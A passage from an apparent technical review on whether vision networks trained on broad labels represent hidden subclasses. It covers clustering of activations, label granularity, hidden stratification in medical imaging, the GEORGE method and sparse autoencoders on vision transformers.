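The figures support only the narrow conclusion that single units did not correspond to subclasses without competition, whereas Li and colleagues concluded that no subclass concepts emerged. Suppose a group has two units, with activations of about (9, 2) for beavers and (9, 4) for dolphins. The first unit is always the more active and is assigned only one animal's name, so half the photographs are misclassified. K-means or a linear probe would easily separate the two animals using the second unit.

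Training did little to make the control network use more than one unit per group, because the score depends only on the highest activation. If the same unit had the highest activation for all five subclasses, accuracy would be about 20%, close to the measured 22.47%. The below-chance accuracy on the ImageNet photographs probably has another cause. The chance figure assumes that the superclass is already known, while the measured accuracy seems to include mistakes about the superclass.

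The similarity of the merged classes may also explain part of the disagreement. CIFAR-100's superclasses group related things, whereas Yang and colleagues merged airplanes with dogs. Clustering the control network's activations would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues reported results only for units.

### Incomplete collapse and earlier layers

More recent work suggests that full collapse is less common than the original experiments implied. Papyan and colleagues trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training photographs) and used only 600 photographs per ImageNet class. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) argues that strong augmentation adds variation within each class and hinders collapse in large-scale training. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that NC1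 did not approach zero on two image and two text datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

Variation within a class can also persist in directions that don't separate classes. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained on images of organisms with their taxonomic names. After extensive training, differences within a species persisted in directions at right angles to the differences between species. *CÆNL* (2026) summarises a theoretical analysis of shallow networks in which the conditions for collapse depend on both the network's design and the data's signal-to-noise ratio.

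Training on fewer labels can do more than remove detail from a representation. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on ImageNet divided into between two and 64 broad classes. With as few as eight classes, the networks matched people's judgments of which objects are similar better than a network trained on the usual 1,000. This is only indirect evidence about subclasses, because a good arrangement of broad categories could account for much of the match. But reducing the 1,000-class representation to its main directions did not reproduce the geometry of the networks trained on broad labels, so those networks had not simply learned a less detailed version of it.

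Subclasses are also hard to find in the last layer. Rangamani and colleagues measured scatter throughout several networks and found that the within-class share generally fell from early to late layers, and stayed small after a certain layer. The layers before that one contain more variation within each class, some of which may separate subclasses.

The main exception to the five-label result is a VGG network that Yang and colleagues trained on the merged labels. Its last layer did not separate airplanes from dogs even early in training, and the researchers could not explain why. The network still had to recognise both, so an earlier layer may well have separated them.

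## ImageNet superclasses: when hidden subclasses can be recovered

Most broad labels, such as "bird" or "boat", cover things that look alike, unlike an experimental label that groups airplanes with dogs. A network trained on labels that cover similar things has less need to distinguish the subclasses. To compare the two cases, Nguyen and Kornblith trained networks on the same photographs grouped into either natural or arbitrary superclasses.

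### Four subclasses under each label

The photographs came from BREEDS, a set of benchmarks that regroups ImageNet's classes. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. WordNet sometimes groups things by abstract meaning, so "umbrella" and "roof" are both kinds of "covering". In BREEDS, classes share a parent only if they have something visible in common.

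Nguyen and Kornblith used three of these benchmarks. One has 13 mixed superclasses, such as "garment" and "bird", another has 17 kinds of living thing, and the third has 26 kinds of object. Each superclass contains four ordinary ImageNet classes as subclasses, each with roughly 1,300 training photographs.

The networks trained only on the superclass labels. The researchers then recorded one layer's activations for new photographs and ran agglomerative clustering separately within each superclass, so the clustering only had to separate four kinds of bird, not birds from garments. They set the number of clusters to four or a multiple of four, up to 40, because a subclass may contain finer groups.

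### Purity and adjusted mutual information

Purity is the share of photographs that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster. Here is an invented example with 12 photographs of dogs.

| Cluster | Huskies | Pugs | Poodles | Photographs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The purity is 8/12, or 0.67. Even dividing these photographs at random into three groups of four would give 0.55 on average, because every group has a most common subclass.

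Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for chance. It starts from the mutual information between the clusters $U$ and the subclasses $V$, which measures how much a photograph's cluster reveals about its subclass:

$$I(U;V) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

Here $p(u,v)$ is the share of photographs that are in cluster $u$ and belong to subclass $v$. The adjusted score is

$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I - \mathrm{E}[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(U)+H(V)\right) - \mathrm{E}[I]}$$

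where $\mathrm{E}[I]$ is the average for random clusters of the same sizes, and the entropies $H(U)$ and $H(V)$ give the value that a perfect match would reach. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect match. For the dogs, $I$ is 0.377, $\mathrm{E}[I]$ is 0.233 and both entropies are 1.099, so the AMI is only 0.17.

### Natural and shuffled superclasses

Nguyen and Kornblith found that with natural superclasses, AMI was low but above zero throughout the networks. In the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, purity was between 0.36 and 0.38 on all three benchmarks. Each superclass has 200 ImageNet validation photographs, 50 from each of its four subclasses, and dividing them randomly into four clusters of 50 would give an average purity of about 0.31. The clusters therefore reflected the subclasses only slightly.

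The researchers then randomly reassigned the subclasses in the benchmark with 13 superclasses, four to each label, so one label might cover a parrot, an armchair, a coat and a violin. AMI rose substantially in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with the largest gains near the output. Shuffling the subclasses of the 17 kinds of living thing had the same effect.

The photographs and the number of subclasses per label stayed the same, so the way the subclasses were grouped must explain the difference. Better classification doesn't explain it, because accuracy on the superclasses fell after shuffling, from 92.2% to 88.3% for ResNet-50 and from 86.3% to 76.5% for VGG-16.

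Nguyen and Kornblith explain the difference using their distinction between shared and separate features. Birds share beaks and feathers, but a parrot and an armchair have no such features in common, so the simplest solution may be to learn separate features for each.

Part of the gain probably arises simply because a parrot and an armchair are easier to tell apart than two birds in almost any representation, even an untrained one. But that alone would not easily explain why the gain was largest near the output, where the labels have the most direct influence.

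The five-label experiment, which includes airplanes and dogs, resembles the shuffled case. Full-body horses and mounted horses are natural subclasses, so we should expect clustering to recover them much less cleanly.

### The layer with the clearest clusters

Subclasses tended to be easier to recover from deeper layers. Nguyen and Kornblith also trained linear probes to predict the subclasses from each layer, and the probes' accuracy rose almost continuously with depth. Cluster quality rose less smoothly and differed markedly even between layers in the same block of ResNet-50. Clustering depends on the largest differences between the images' representations, so a change in how strongly a layer represents pose or background could disrupt the clusters without affecting the probe.

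This rise is compatible with the finding of Rangamani and colleagues that variation within a class shrinks towards the output. Cluster quality depends on how the remaining variation is arranged, and even small differences can separate photographs by subclass.

The best layer depended on the network's design. It was at the end of ResNet-50, but in VGG-16 it was the first of three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations using their average and spread over a batch of photographs. Adding batch normalization to VGG-16 improved the clusters in its intermediate layers and made an earlier layer the best one, but didn't change the highest AMI. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations for each photograph separately, had a smaller effect. Nguyen and Kornblith find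 these differences perplexing and know of no explanation.

The best AMI of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, was lower than ResNet-50's on both groupings and lower than VGG-16's on the shuffled one. The paper's introduction describes the ResNets as performing similarly to the transformers, but its appendix gives ViT-B an accuracy of 81.3% on the natural superclasses, compared with 92.2% for ResNet-50. Transformers usually need many training photographs, and this benchmark has only about 68,000, so the low AMI may be due to poor training rather than a property of transformers.

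### Similar scores, different clusters

Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same design produce different networks. Nguyen and Kornblith compared three runs and found that each layer's AMI was very similar across runs, but the clusters often contained different photographs.

They measured agreement between runs with the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of photographs that two clusterings treat alike, either by putting both in one cluster or by separating them. After a correction for chance, 0 means the clusterings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

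Suppose four photographs show a husky on snow, a husky on grass, a pug on snow and a pug on grass. If one run groups them by breed and another by ground, the two groupings agree on whether photographs belong together for only two of the six pairs, fewer than expected by chance. But both networks may represent breed and ground accurately, and differ only in whether breed or ground changes the activations more.

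With natural superclasses, different runs agreed little in most layers. VGG-16's runs agreed most in the first convolutional layer, probably because simple properties such as colour reach that layer in much the same form whatever the random weights are. With shuffled labels, agreement was much higher in the last few layers, where the clusters also matched the subclasses best.

A cluster from a single run is therefore weak evidence of a concept. If a group of mounted horses appears in one run but not the next, it may depend more on the random starting weights than on the horses. A group that appears in several runs is stronger evidence, although it could still reflect a quirk of the photographs, such as the near-duplicate cars in CIFAR-10. If a group doesn't reappear, the second network may still distinguish those images more weakly, and a probe trained on that network could check for this.

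### Pretraining with finer and coarser labels

If broad labels leave natural subclasses hard to recover, finer labels should produce different features. Hong, Cui and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), using ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many photographs as the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. They replaced each label with a more general one from higher in the WordNet hierarchy, trained a vision transformer on the relabeled photographs, and then trained it further on the standard ImageNet.

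| Labels in pretraining | Accuracy on the usual 1,000 classes |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |
| No ImageNet-21k pretraining | 77.91% |

With 519 labels, pretraining on the much larger collection did not improve accuracy over pretraining on the usual ImageNet alone. The researchers discarded the output layer after pretraining, so the labels must have affected accuracy through the features in the other layers.

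The theorem by Hong and colleagues about shared ear shapes and breed-specific fur suggests why. If there are ten equally common breeds, every cat photograph shows the ear shape but only one in ten shows a given breed's fur, so learning the fur does little to help a network trained on the label "cat". With breed labels, every photograph in a class shows that breed's fur, which becomes as easy to learn as the ears.

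In the formal model, an image consists of patches, and a patch that contains a feature has the form

$$x_p = \alpha_p v + \zeta_p$$

where $v$ is the feature's direction, $\alpha_p$ is close to 1 and $\zeta_p$ is noise. An easy image contains both the shared feature and the subclass feature. A hard image lacks the shared one and contains distracting patches, including faint traces of the other superclass. Even very long training on broad labels doesn't remove the errors on hard images. The theorem assumes training on easy images alone, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge exaggerates the effect.

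In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues pretrained networks on photographs of plants and animals and tested them on 11 broad groups. The error fell as the pretraining labels became finer, then rose again as they became finer still. Random labels gave the worst results, so the benefit can't come from the number of labels alone.

Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, found that the benefit also depends on which subclasses share a label. They trained small networks on cats, dogs, cars and trucks, using either broad labels or the four original ones, and compared the results. They added up the four-label networks' probabilities for the relevant subclasses to get a broad answer.

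Finer labels never helped when the task was to separate animals from vehicles. A network can do that by detecting wheels and paws, so learning to tell cats from dogs is extra work. Finer labels consistently helped when one broad class contained cats and trucks and the other contained dogs and cars, because that task already required telling cats from dogs. The shuffled superclasses similarly required networks to learn about each subclass. Pirovano and colleagues mostly used networks with one hidden layer, and found that finer labels tended to help when a network had many weights relative to its training data.

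Nguyen and Kornblith compared networks trained on subclass and superclass labels by clustering unfamiliar photographs from four other collections, including flowers, cars and aerial views. Training on subclass labels had a smaller effect here, improving cluster purity only slightly except on a collection of cat and dog breeds, many of which were also among the training subclasses.

### Broad categories come first in training

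A network trained on fine labels learns broad categories before fine ones. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained several networks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and counted an answer as broadly correct if it fell in the right superclass. Mistaking a husky for a Persian cat was broadly correct, since both are animals. The three superclasses were artefacts (522 classes), animals (398) and other (80).

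Choosing among three answers is easier than choosing among 1,000, so the researchers also divided the classes at random into three groups of the same sizes. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its maximum accuracy after 6 epochs for the natural superclasses and after 64 for the random ones. Malashin and colleagues suggest that features common to many classes receive more training because they occur more often.

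The researchers also compared distances between classes in the representation with distances between their names in WordNet. In the upper layers, the correlation rose rapidly in the first five epochs and reached about 0.6 midway through training. It then declined, as we would expect if neural collapse moves all the class centres towards equal distances from each other.

Malashin and colleagues found that probes on higher layers were more accurate for both broad and narrow categories, and that no intermediate layer matched the top layer for the broad ones. They found no support for the idea that early layers represent broad categories and late layers narrow ones. Although "animal" is a broad category, it isn't a low-level concept, and a network still needs its late layers to recognise an animal.

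### Units for "mammal"

In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi looked for single units that contribute to broad categories in networks trained on fine labels. ImageNet has labels for huskies and Persian cats, but none for mammals. The fine labels imply the broader category, since every husky and every Persian cat is a mammal, but no training label groups the two.

The method first finds the positions in a layer that most affect the network's response to a concept. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations at those positions from the background and from other concepts. Finally, it estimates each unit's contribution by adding the unit to random sets of other units:

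$$\phi_d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(L^{S_i\cup\{d\}}(r)-L^{S_i}(r)\right)\right|$$

Here $R$ is the collection of positions, $S_i$ is one of $M$ random sets, and $L^{S}(r)$ is the confidence of a classifier retrained with the units in $S$ intact and the others randomised. If adding unit $d$ raises the confidence at one position by 0.2 with one set and 0.1 with another, its contribution there is the average, 0.15. This score is a version of the Shapley value from game theory, and it can be positive for a unit that is useful only in combination with others.

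In five layers of VGG-19, ordered from earliest to latest, the classifier for "mammal" had F1 scores of 0.04, 0.11, 0.46, 0.66 and about 0.8. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of mammal positions the classifier finds. In the last of these layers, unit 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine".

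Wang and colleagues checked such classifiers by using them to locate objects. An "animal" classifier with only the top 10% of units from a layer of VGG-16 correctly located the bird in 66.6% of photographs from a bird collection. One unit contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier responded to car wheels. The units in the animal classifier respond to animals, but they don't necessarily represent the general concept of an animal. A "mammal" classifier could succeed by adding up units for dogs, cats and bears, just as the toy horse classifier adds A and B. Random groups of classes, like those in *Hypernym Bias*, would be a useful control here too.

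*HINT* can't look for subclasses below the training labels, because it takes its concepts from those labels and the categories above them.

### Training a network to find finer classes

To train a network deliberately to learn finer classes, researchers need a signal besides the broad labels. *Grafit* (Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2020) gets this signal from the photographs themselves. One part of its training loss gives photographs with the same broad label similar representations. The other part does the same for altered versions of one photograph, much as Böhm and colleagues did for their map. This second part encourages the network to keep details that the broad label leaves out.

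The researchers trained the network on 127 broad ImageNet classes, then used it to sort photographs into the usual 1,000 classes by comparing each photograph with its nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 16.3% higher than in earlier work and 9.5% higher than with their own network trained on broad labels alone. Training on broad labels alone had evidently missed finer distinctions that could be learned from the photographs. According to *Twofold Debiasing Enhances Fine-Grained Learning with Coarse Labels* (2025), combining broad labels with this kind of signal is still the predominant approach when few fine labels are available.

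*Learning Separable Fine-Grained Representation via Dendrogram Construction from Coarse Labels* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also avoids fixing the number of finer classes in advance. Its method starts with many small clusters inside each broad class and repeatedly merges similar ones, producing a tree called a dendrogram. Between merges, it trains the network with the current clusters as provisional labels, so the clusters and the representation influence each other.

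The paper's supplement reports a test on photographs of 1,010 species. The score was the percentage of photographs for which at least one of the five most similar photographs showed the same species. The new method scored 47.57% after training with only three labels (animals, plants and fungi), compared with 37.40% for *Grafit*. When trained on all the species labels, it scored 76.84%. The methods started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't show how much the three labels contributed.

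The tree for plants did not match biological classification exactly, because species that look alike are not always closely related. In CIFAR-100, the method also divided the existing subclass "beetle" into smaller groups, which the researchers identified as types such as ladybugs and aphids. Aphids are not beetles, so either that name or the group itself is doubtful.

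## Chest X-rays: hidden subclasses that change the error rate

A network can cause harm if it makes many more mistakes on an unlabelled subclass than on the rest of its class. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their best-known example involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung.

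### Collapsed lungs with and without chest drains

CXR-14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 conditions. For a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a convolutional network that someone else had trained on this collection. Many of the cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) that the network missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain.

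The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

The overall figure hides this failure because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. Suppose a network detects 76 of 80 cases with drains and 10 of 20 without. It detects 86% overall, but a doctor looking for collapsed lungs that nobody has treated yet would miss half of them. Testing on new images from the same collection doesn't reveal the problem, because they contain the same mixture. (The published AUCs don't combine quite so neatly. Weighting 0.94 and 0.77 by the number of cases gives 0.91, so the overall figure may rest on a slightly different comparison.)

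The radiologist noticed the drains first, although Nguyen and Kornblith credit clustering with revealing them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tested whether clustering could have found them. They ran k-means on the network's last hidden layer for only the pneumothorax images, with two to five clusters, and looked for a pair of clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error one.

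The same procedure failed on MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal". The AUC was 0.98 for abnormal images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing worn joints, yet each kind was about equally common in the high-error and low-error clusters. A large difference in performance between subclasses therefore doesn't guarantee that clustering will reveal them.

It is also unclear how much the CXR-14 network relied on the drains. Its AUC of 0.77 on cases without them means it detected something else too. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference may be that treated cases had more accurate labels. Erasing the drains from the images would have been a more direct test.

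Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes a study that excluded images with drains. Seah et al. (2021) tested a more comprehensively trained network on several subgroups of patients. Their abstract reports an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and says the network did not perform meaningfully worse on any subgroup.

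### GEORGE, step by step

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) presents GEORGE, a method that looks for subclasses on which a model performs poorly and tries to improve its performance on them, without using subclass labels.

1. Train a network on the broad labels in the usual way.
2. Record the activations in its second-to-last layer and reduce them to one or two numbers per image.
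3. Cluster the images within each class. A program tries between two and ten clusters and keeps the number that separates the images best. It may then split off smaller clusters, since ordinary clustering often misses rare groups.
4. Train a new network, treating each cluster as a group and minimising the loss of whichever group does worst.

The last step changes what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all $n$ images, whereas GEORGE looks for the network $f$ that achieves

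$$\min_f \max_c \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,z_i=c}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the cluster of image $i$, $n_c$ is the number of images in cluster $c$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one image.

Here is an invented choice between two networks, using 100 images of collapsed lungs.

| | Loss of network P | Loss of network Q |
|---|---|---|
| 80 images with drains | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 20 images without drains | 1.00 | 0.40 |
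| Average over all 100 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Worse of the two groups | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training selects P, while minimizing the worst group's loss selects Q. GEORGE can select Q even if its clusters don't perfectly separate images with drains from those without. Suppose one cluster contains 16 of the images without drains and eight with drains, and the other contains the rest. The higher of the two cluster losses is 0.70 under P and 0.37 under Q, so GEORGE still selects Q. But if drains were equally common in both clusters, each cluster would have the same loss as the whole class, and GEORGE would select P, like ordinary training.

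An example from Sohoni and colleagues shows how a network like Q could exist. It has two classes, each containing a large group and a small one. In class +1, the large group is centred at (4, 4) and the small one at (−4, 2). In class −1, the large group is centred at (−4, −4) and the small one at (4, −2). A linear classifier outputs +1 if a weighted sum of the two coordinates is positive.

If the small groups are rare enough, ordinary training gives both coordinates almost equal weight. With weights of 1 and 1, the small group in class +1 scores −4 + 2 = −2, so it is misclassified. Training on the worst group pushes the weights toward a ratio of −1 to 4. With weights of −1 and 4, both centres in class +1 score 12 and both in class −1 score −12. The small groups were too rare to affect the average much, but they were not inherently difficult to classify.

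### Results on four datasets

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four image datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and 95% of the training images show the bird against the matching background. In U-MNIST, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five, and most of the 8s have been removed. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person is blond, and only 6% of the blond people are men. In ISIC, the task is to tell whether a skin lesion is malignant, and 48% of the benign images contain a coloured patch.

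The table gives the performance on the worst subclass, or on the named subclass for ISIC.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Training with the true subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| ISIC, benign without a patch (AUC) | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| ISIC, benign but needing a biopsy (AUC) | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

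The 90.7% for Waterbirds comes from *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026). GEORGE lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 points on the first three datasets. Sohoni and colleagues also report a gain of up to 22 points, from 60.7% to 83.3% on Waterbirds. That result depended on choosing the final network with validation images in which the rare groups counted for more than they did in training.

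GEORGE helped on Waterbirds even though its clusters were impure. The cluster that best matched water birds on land contained 91% of them, but these birds made up only 19% of the cluster. For Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE clustered images only by their distance from the boundary between the two classes. As Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge, this essentially picks out the images that the first network got wrong or nearly wrong. Such clusters can help with retraining, but they are weak evidence that the network represents the background as a separate concept.

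The ISIC clusters are better evidence of a latent concept. Images with and without patches fell into different clusters over 99% of the time. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also found a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each of the other clusters. Nobody had supplied this distinction as a subclass, and it matters in practice because the network's AUC is 0.957 overall but only 0.875 for these lesions. Retraining didn't help, even with the true labels for patches, so these lesions may be harder to classify.

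### When clustering misses a subclass

As with complete neural collapse, clustering can't separate two subclasses whose last-layer activations have the same distribution. Sohoni and colleagues point out that the network must perform equally well on both, because its answer depends only on those activations. In practice, subclasses often overlap only partly, so their error rates can differ even though they don't form separate clusters. This may be what happened on MURA.

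The choice of network also matters. A small convolutional network separated the digits in U-MNIST clearly, but a fully connected network did much worse. For CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues replaced the first network's activations with those of BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection. The share of blond men in the best-matching cluster rose from 14% to 93%, and accuracy on the worst subclass rose to 87.3%. But BiT gave worse results on the other three datasets, and on U-MNIST it never put the 8s in their own cluster. Choosing activations by GEORGE's automatic measure of cluster quality would also have ruled out BiT for CelebA, where it worked best.

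Using more clusters can lower accuracy on the worst subclass. On U-MNIST, that accuracy was 96.3% with five clusters per class but 90.8% with 100. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) reports a similar problem when adapting large pretrained vision models, where very fine groups prevented effective training on the worst group.

A clear cluster may also have no medical meaning. The benign ISIC images with patches often split further by patch colour, which is unlikely to matter for a diagnosis. A doctor therefore still has to examine the clusters, as the radiologist examined the network's mistakes.

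### A larger test in 2026

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test of discovered groups in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They used 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records and trained a ResNet-50 to detect an enlarged heart. To find groups, they combined the classifier's predictions with image features from CLIP, a pretrained language-and-image model. They fitted 15 clusters to 22,263 validation images and assigned 22,281 test images to them.

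Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these 15 discovered groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across 17 groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex, race and the angle of the X-ray. Sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the classifier detected, ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the discovered groups and from 0.39 to 0.60 across the other 17.

This comparison probably favours the discovered groups. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the classifier labelled almost every image "enlarged heart", so its sensitivity was 0.98 but it correctly classified only 2% of the healthy hearts. Because the clustering used the classifier's predictions, we should expect some groups to consist mainly of positive or negative predictions, whatever the images have in common. Grouping images by the predictions alone would have shown how much the image features added.

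Bissoto and colleagues also tested the method on subgroups they had created themselves, as they had in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025). They added bright vertical lines to some X-rays and a hospital tag, similar to the source tag in the horse photographs, to others or the same ones. Each mark appeared more often when the heart was enlarged. The method found separate groups for all four combinations of line and tag. They designed these marks to influence the network, so subtler differences may be harder to find.

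In the real images, the group with the second-lowest accuracy included many images with pacemakers. The researchers retrained the classifier to do better on that group, without using any pacemaker labels. On the 200 test images labeled for pacemakers, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for enlarged and normal hearts) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, this gain could be due to chance.

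Other groups remained unexplained. Two groups of side-view X-rays had similar records but accuracies of 0.91 and 0.85. When the researchers replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a similar model trained on medical data, the differences in performance were about as large, but four of the 15 groups were associated with lung disease, up from none. The groups therefore depend partly on the model that supplies the features, and they reveal less about the classifier's own representation than clusters in its hidden layers would.

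Clusters also vary between training runs, as they did with the ImageNet superclasses, but they may still help find mistakes. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) reports that the discovered groups consistently contained images with higher error rates across five datasets, including chest X-rays and skin lesions, although the exact images differed between independently trained networks.

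The evidence for retraining on inferred groups is weaker. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on images of eyes, skin and chests. Training on the worst inferred group gave the lowest worst-group accuracy on all three image types. On chest X-rays it reached 48.1%, compared with 77.7% for a method that retrains only the last layer. The researchers note that worst-group training is less suited to missing records. When they instead formed groups from predicted attributes, such as age and image quality, and calibrated those predictions on a small labelled set, its worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays rose to 61.4%.

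Retraining may not require clustering. Garg and colleagues treat the images that a network gets wrong as a separate group. Suppose 95% of birds appear on their usual background and the network follows the background 98% of the time. Misclassified birds on an unusual background then make up 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9% of all images, and other misclassified birds make up 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9%, so about 72% of the mistakes come from the rare group. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) also infers groups without clustering and reports strong worst-group accuracy with a pretrained vision transformer whose main weights stay fixed.

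## Vision transformers read with sparse autoencoders

Clustering puts each X-ray in a single group, even if it shows a pacemaker, a chest drain and a hospital tag. A sparse autoencoder could in principle identify all three. It is a second, much simpler network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers increasingly use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in vision transformers, which are designed differently from the convolutional networks in most of the earlier cases.

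### Patches and attention

The large version of CLIP uses a vision transformer that divides images 224 pixels wide into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, each with its own list of activations. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every patch's list with information from the other patches. In simplified form, the update is

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij} V x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the list for patch $i$, $V$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$. The network computes these weights from the contents of the patches, and for each patch they add up to 1. A further step then processes each patch's list separately.

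The sum includes every patch, however far away. Even in the first layer, a patch that shows a riding boot can use information from grass in the opposite corner, whereas a first-layer unit in VGG-16 has a receptive field three pixels wide. Small receptive fields therefore can't explain why the early layers of a vision transformer would hold only simple patterns.

A vision transformer's first layer has access to the whole image, but it has only one step in which to combine the patches, and recognising a rider probably takes several. Training may also lead early layers to give most of the weight to nearby patches. If simple concepts still come before complex ones in a transformer, the likely reasons are the number of processing steps and the training, not how much of the image reaches a unit.

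### A dictionary for activations

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, give a common form of the sparse autoencoder. For a list of activations $x$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\top (x-b)\right)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^\top z + b$$

The encoder weights $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ give every dictionary entry a score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK sets all but the $K$ largest to zero. Each entry has a pattern of activations, stored in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each entry's pattern by its remaining score and adds up the results. The term $b$ is a learned offset. Training uses no labels and adjusts the weights to bring the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$.

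Another version does not fix $K$ and instead minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where the second term penalises the sum of the entries' activations.

In an invented example, a layer has two units and a dictionary of three entries: "grass" with the pattern (1, 0), "horse" with (0.6, 0.8) and "car" with (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses these patterns as its weights, the offset is zero and $K$ is 1.

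| Photograph | Activations | Grass | Horse | Car | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (3, 4) | 3 | **5** | 1.4 | (3, 4) |
| Car | (−3, 4) | 0 | 1.4 | **5** | (−3, 4) |
| Horse on grass | (5, 4) | 5 | **6.2** | 0.2 | (3.72, 4.96) |

The second unit has an activation of 4 for all three photographs, so that unit alone doesn't distinguish horses from cars. The dictionary separates them because its entries are directions that can combine both units. It can also have more entries than the layer has units, so concepts that have to share units can have their own entries.

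When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer, most of the matches between single units and concepts disappeared. The rotation would not have this effect on an autoencoder trained on the rotated activations, because the patterns in its dictionary could rotate with them.

For the last photograph, the autoencoder drops the grass because it can keep only one entry, so its reconstruction is off by 1.6. A larger $K$ would keep the "grass" entry too, but training would then have to adjust the encoder, because the patterns for grass and horse overlap.

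Real dictionaries are far larger, and their entries have no names. A person or another model has to look at the images that activate an entry most and guess what they have in common. Lanza and colleagues had a language-and-image model name each entry from five examples, then used CLIP to check whether the name fit those examples better than other entries' names did. The entry's own name ranked first in 45% of cases and in the top five in 79%. With an earlier naming method, it ranked first in 15%. Some of the misses may be near-synonyms, but a name is still only a hypothesis about what an entry represents.

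### Layers of CLIP and DINOv2

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on six of the 24 layers in CLIP's large vision transformer for *VisualScratchpad*, a tool for inspecting models that answer questions about images. Each autoencoder expanded a patch's 1,024 activations into 32,768 entries. Entries in early layers responded to colours, simple textures and positions in the image, those in middle layers to objects, and those in late layers to whole scenes and events. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a similar progression.

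The order matches the usual account of convolutional networks, and receptive fields can't have produced it here. But the evidence consists of example entries from each layer, without a count or a score, and it doesn't show that colours and textures disappear from the late layers. The boundaries are also approximate. For their case studies, Lim and colleagues chose the nineteenth layer because its entries matched objects well.

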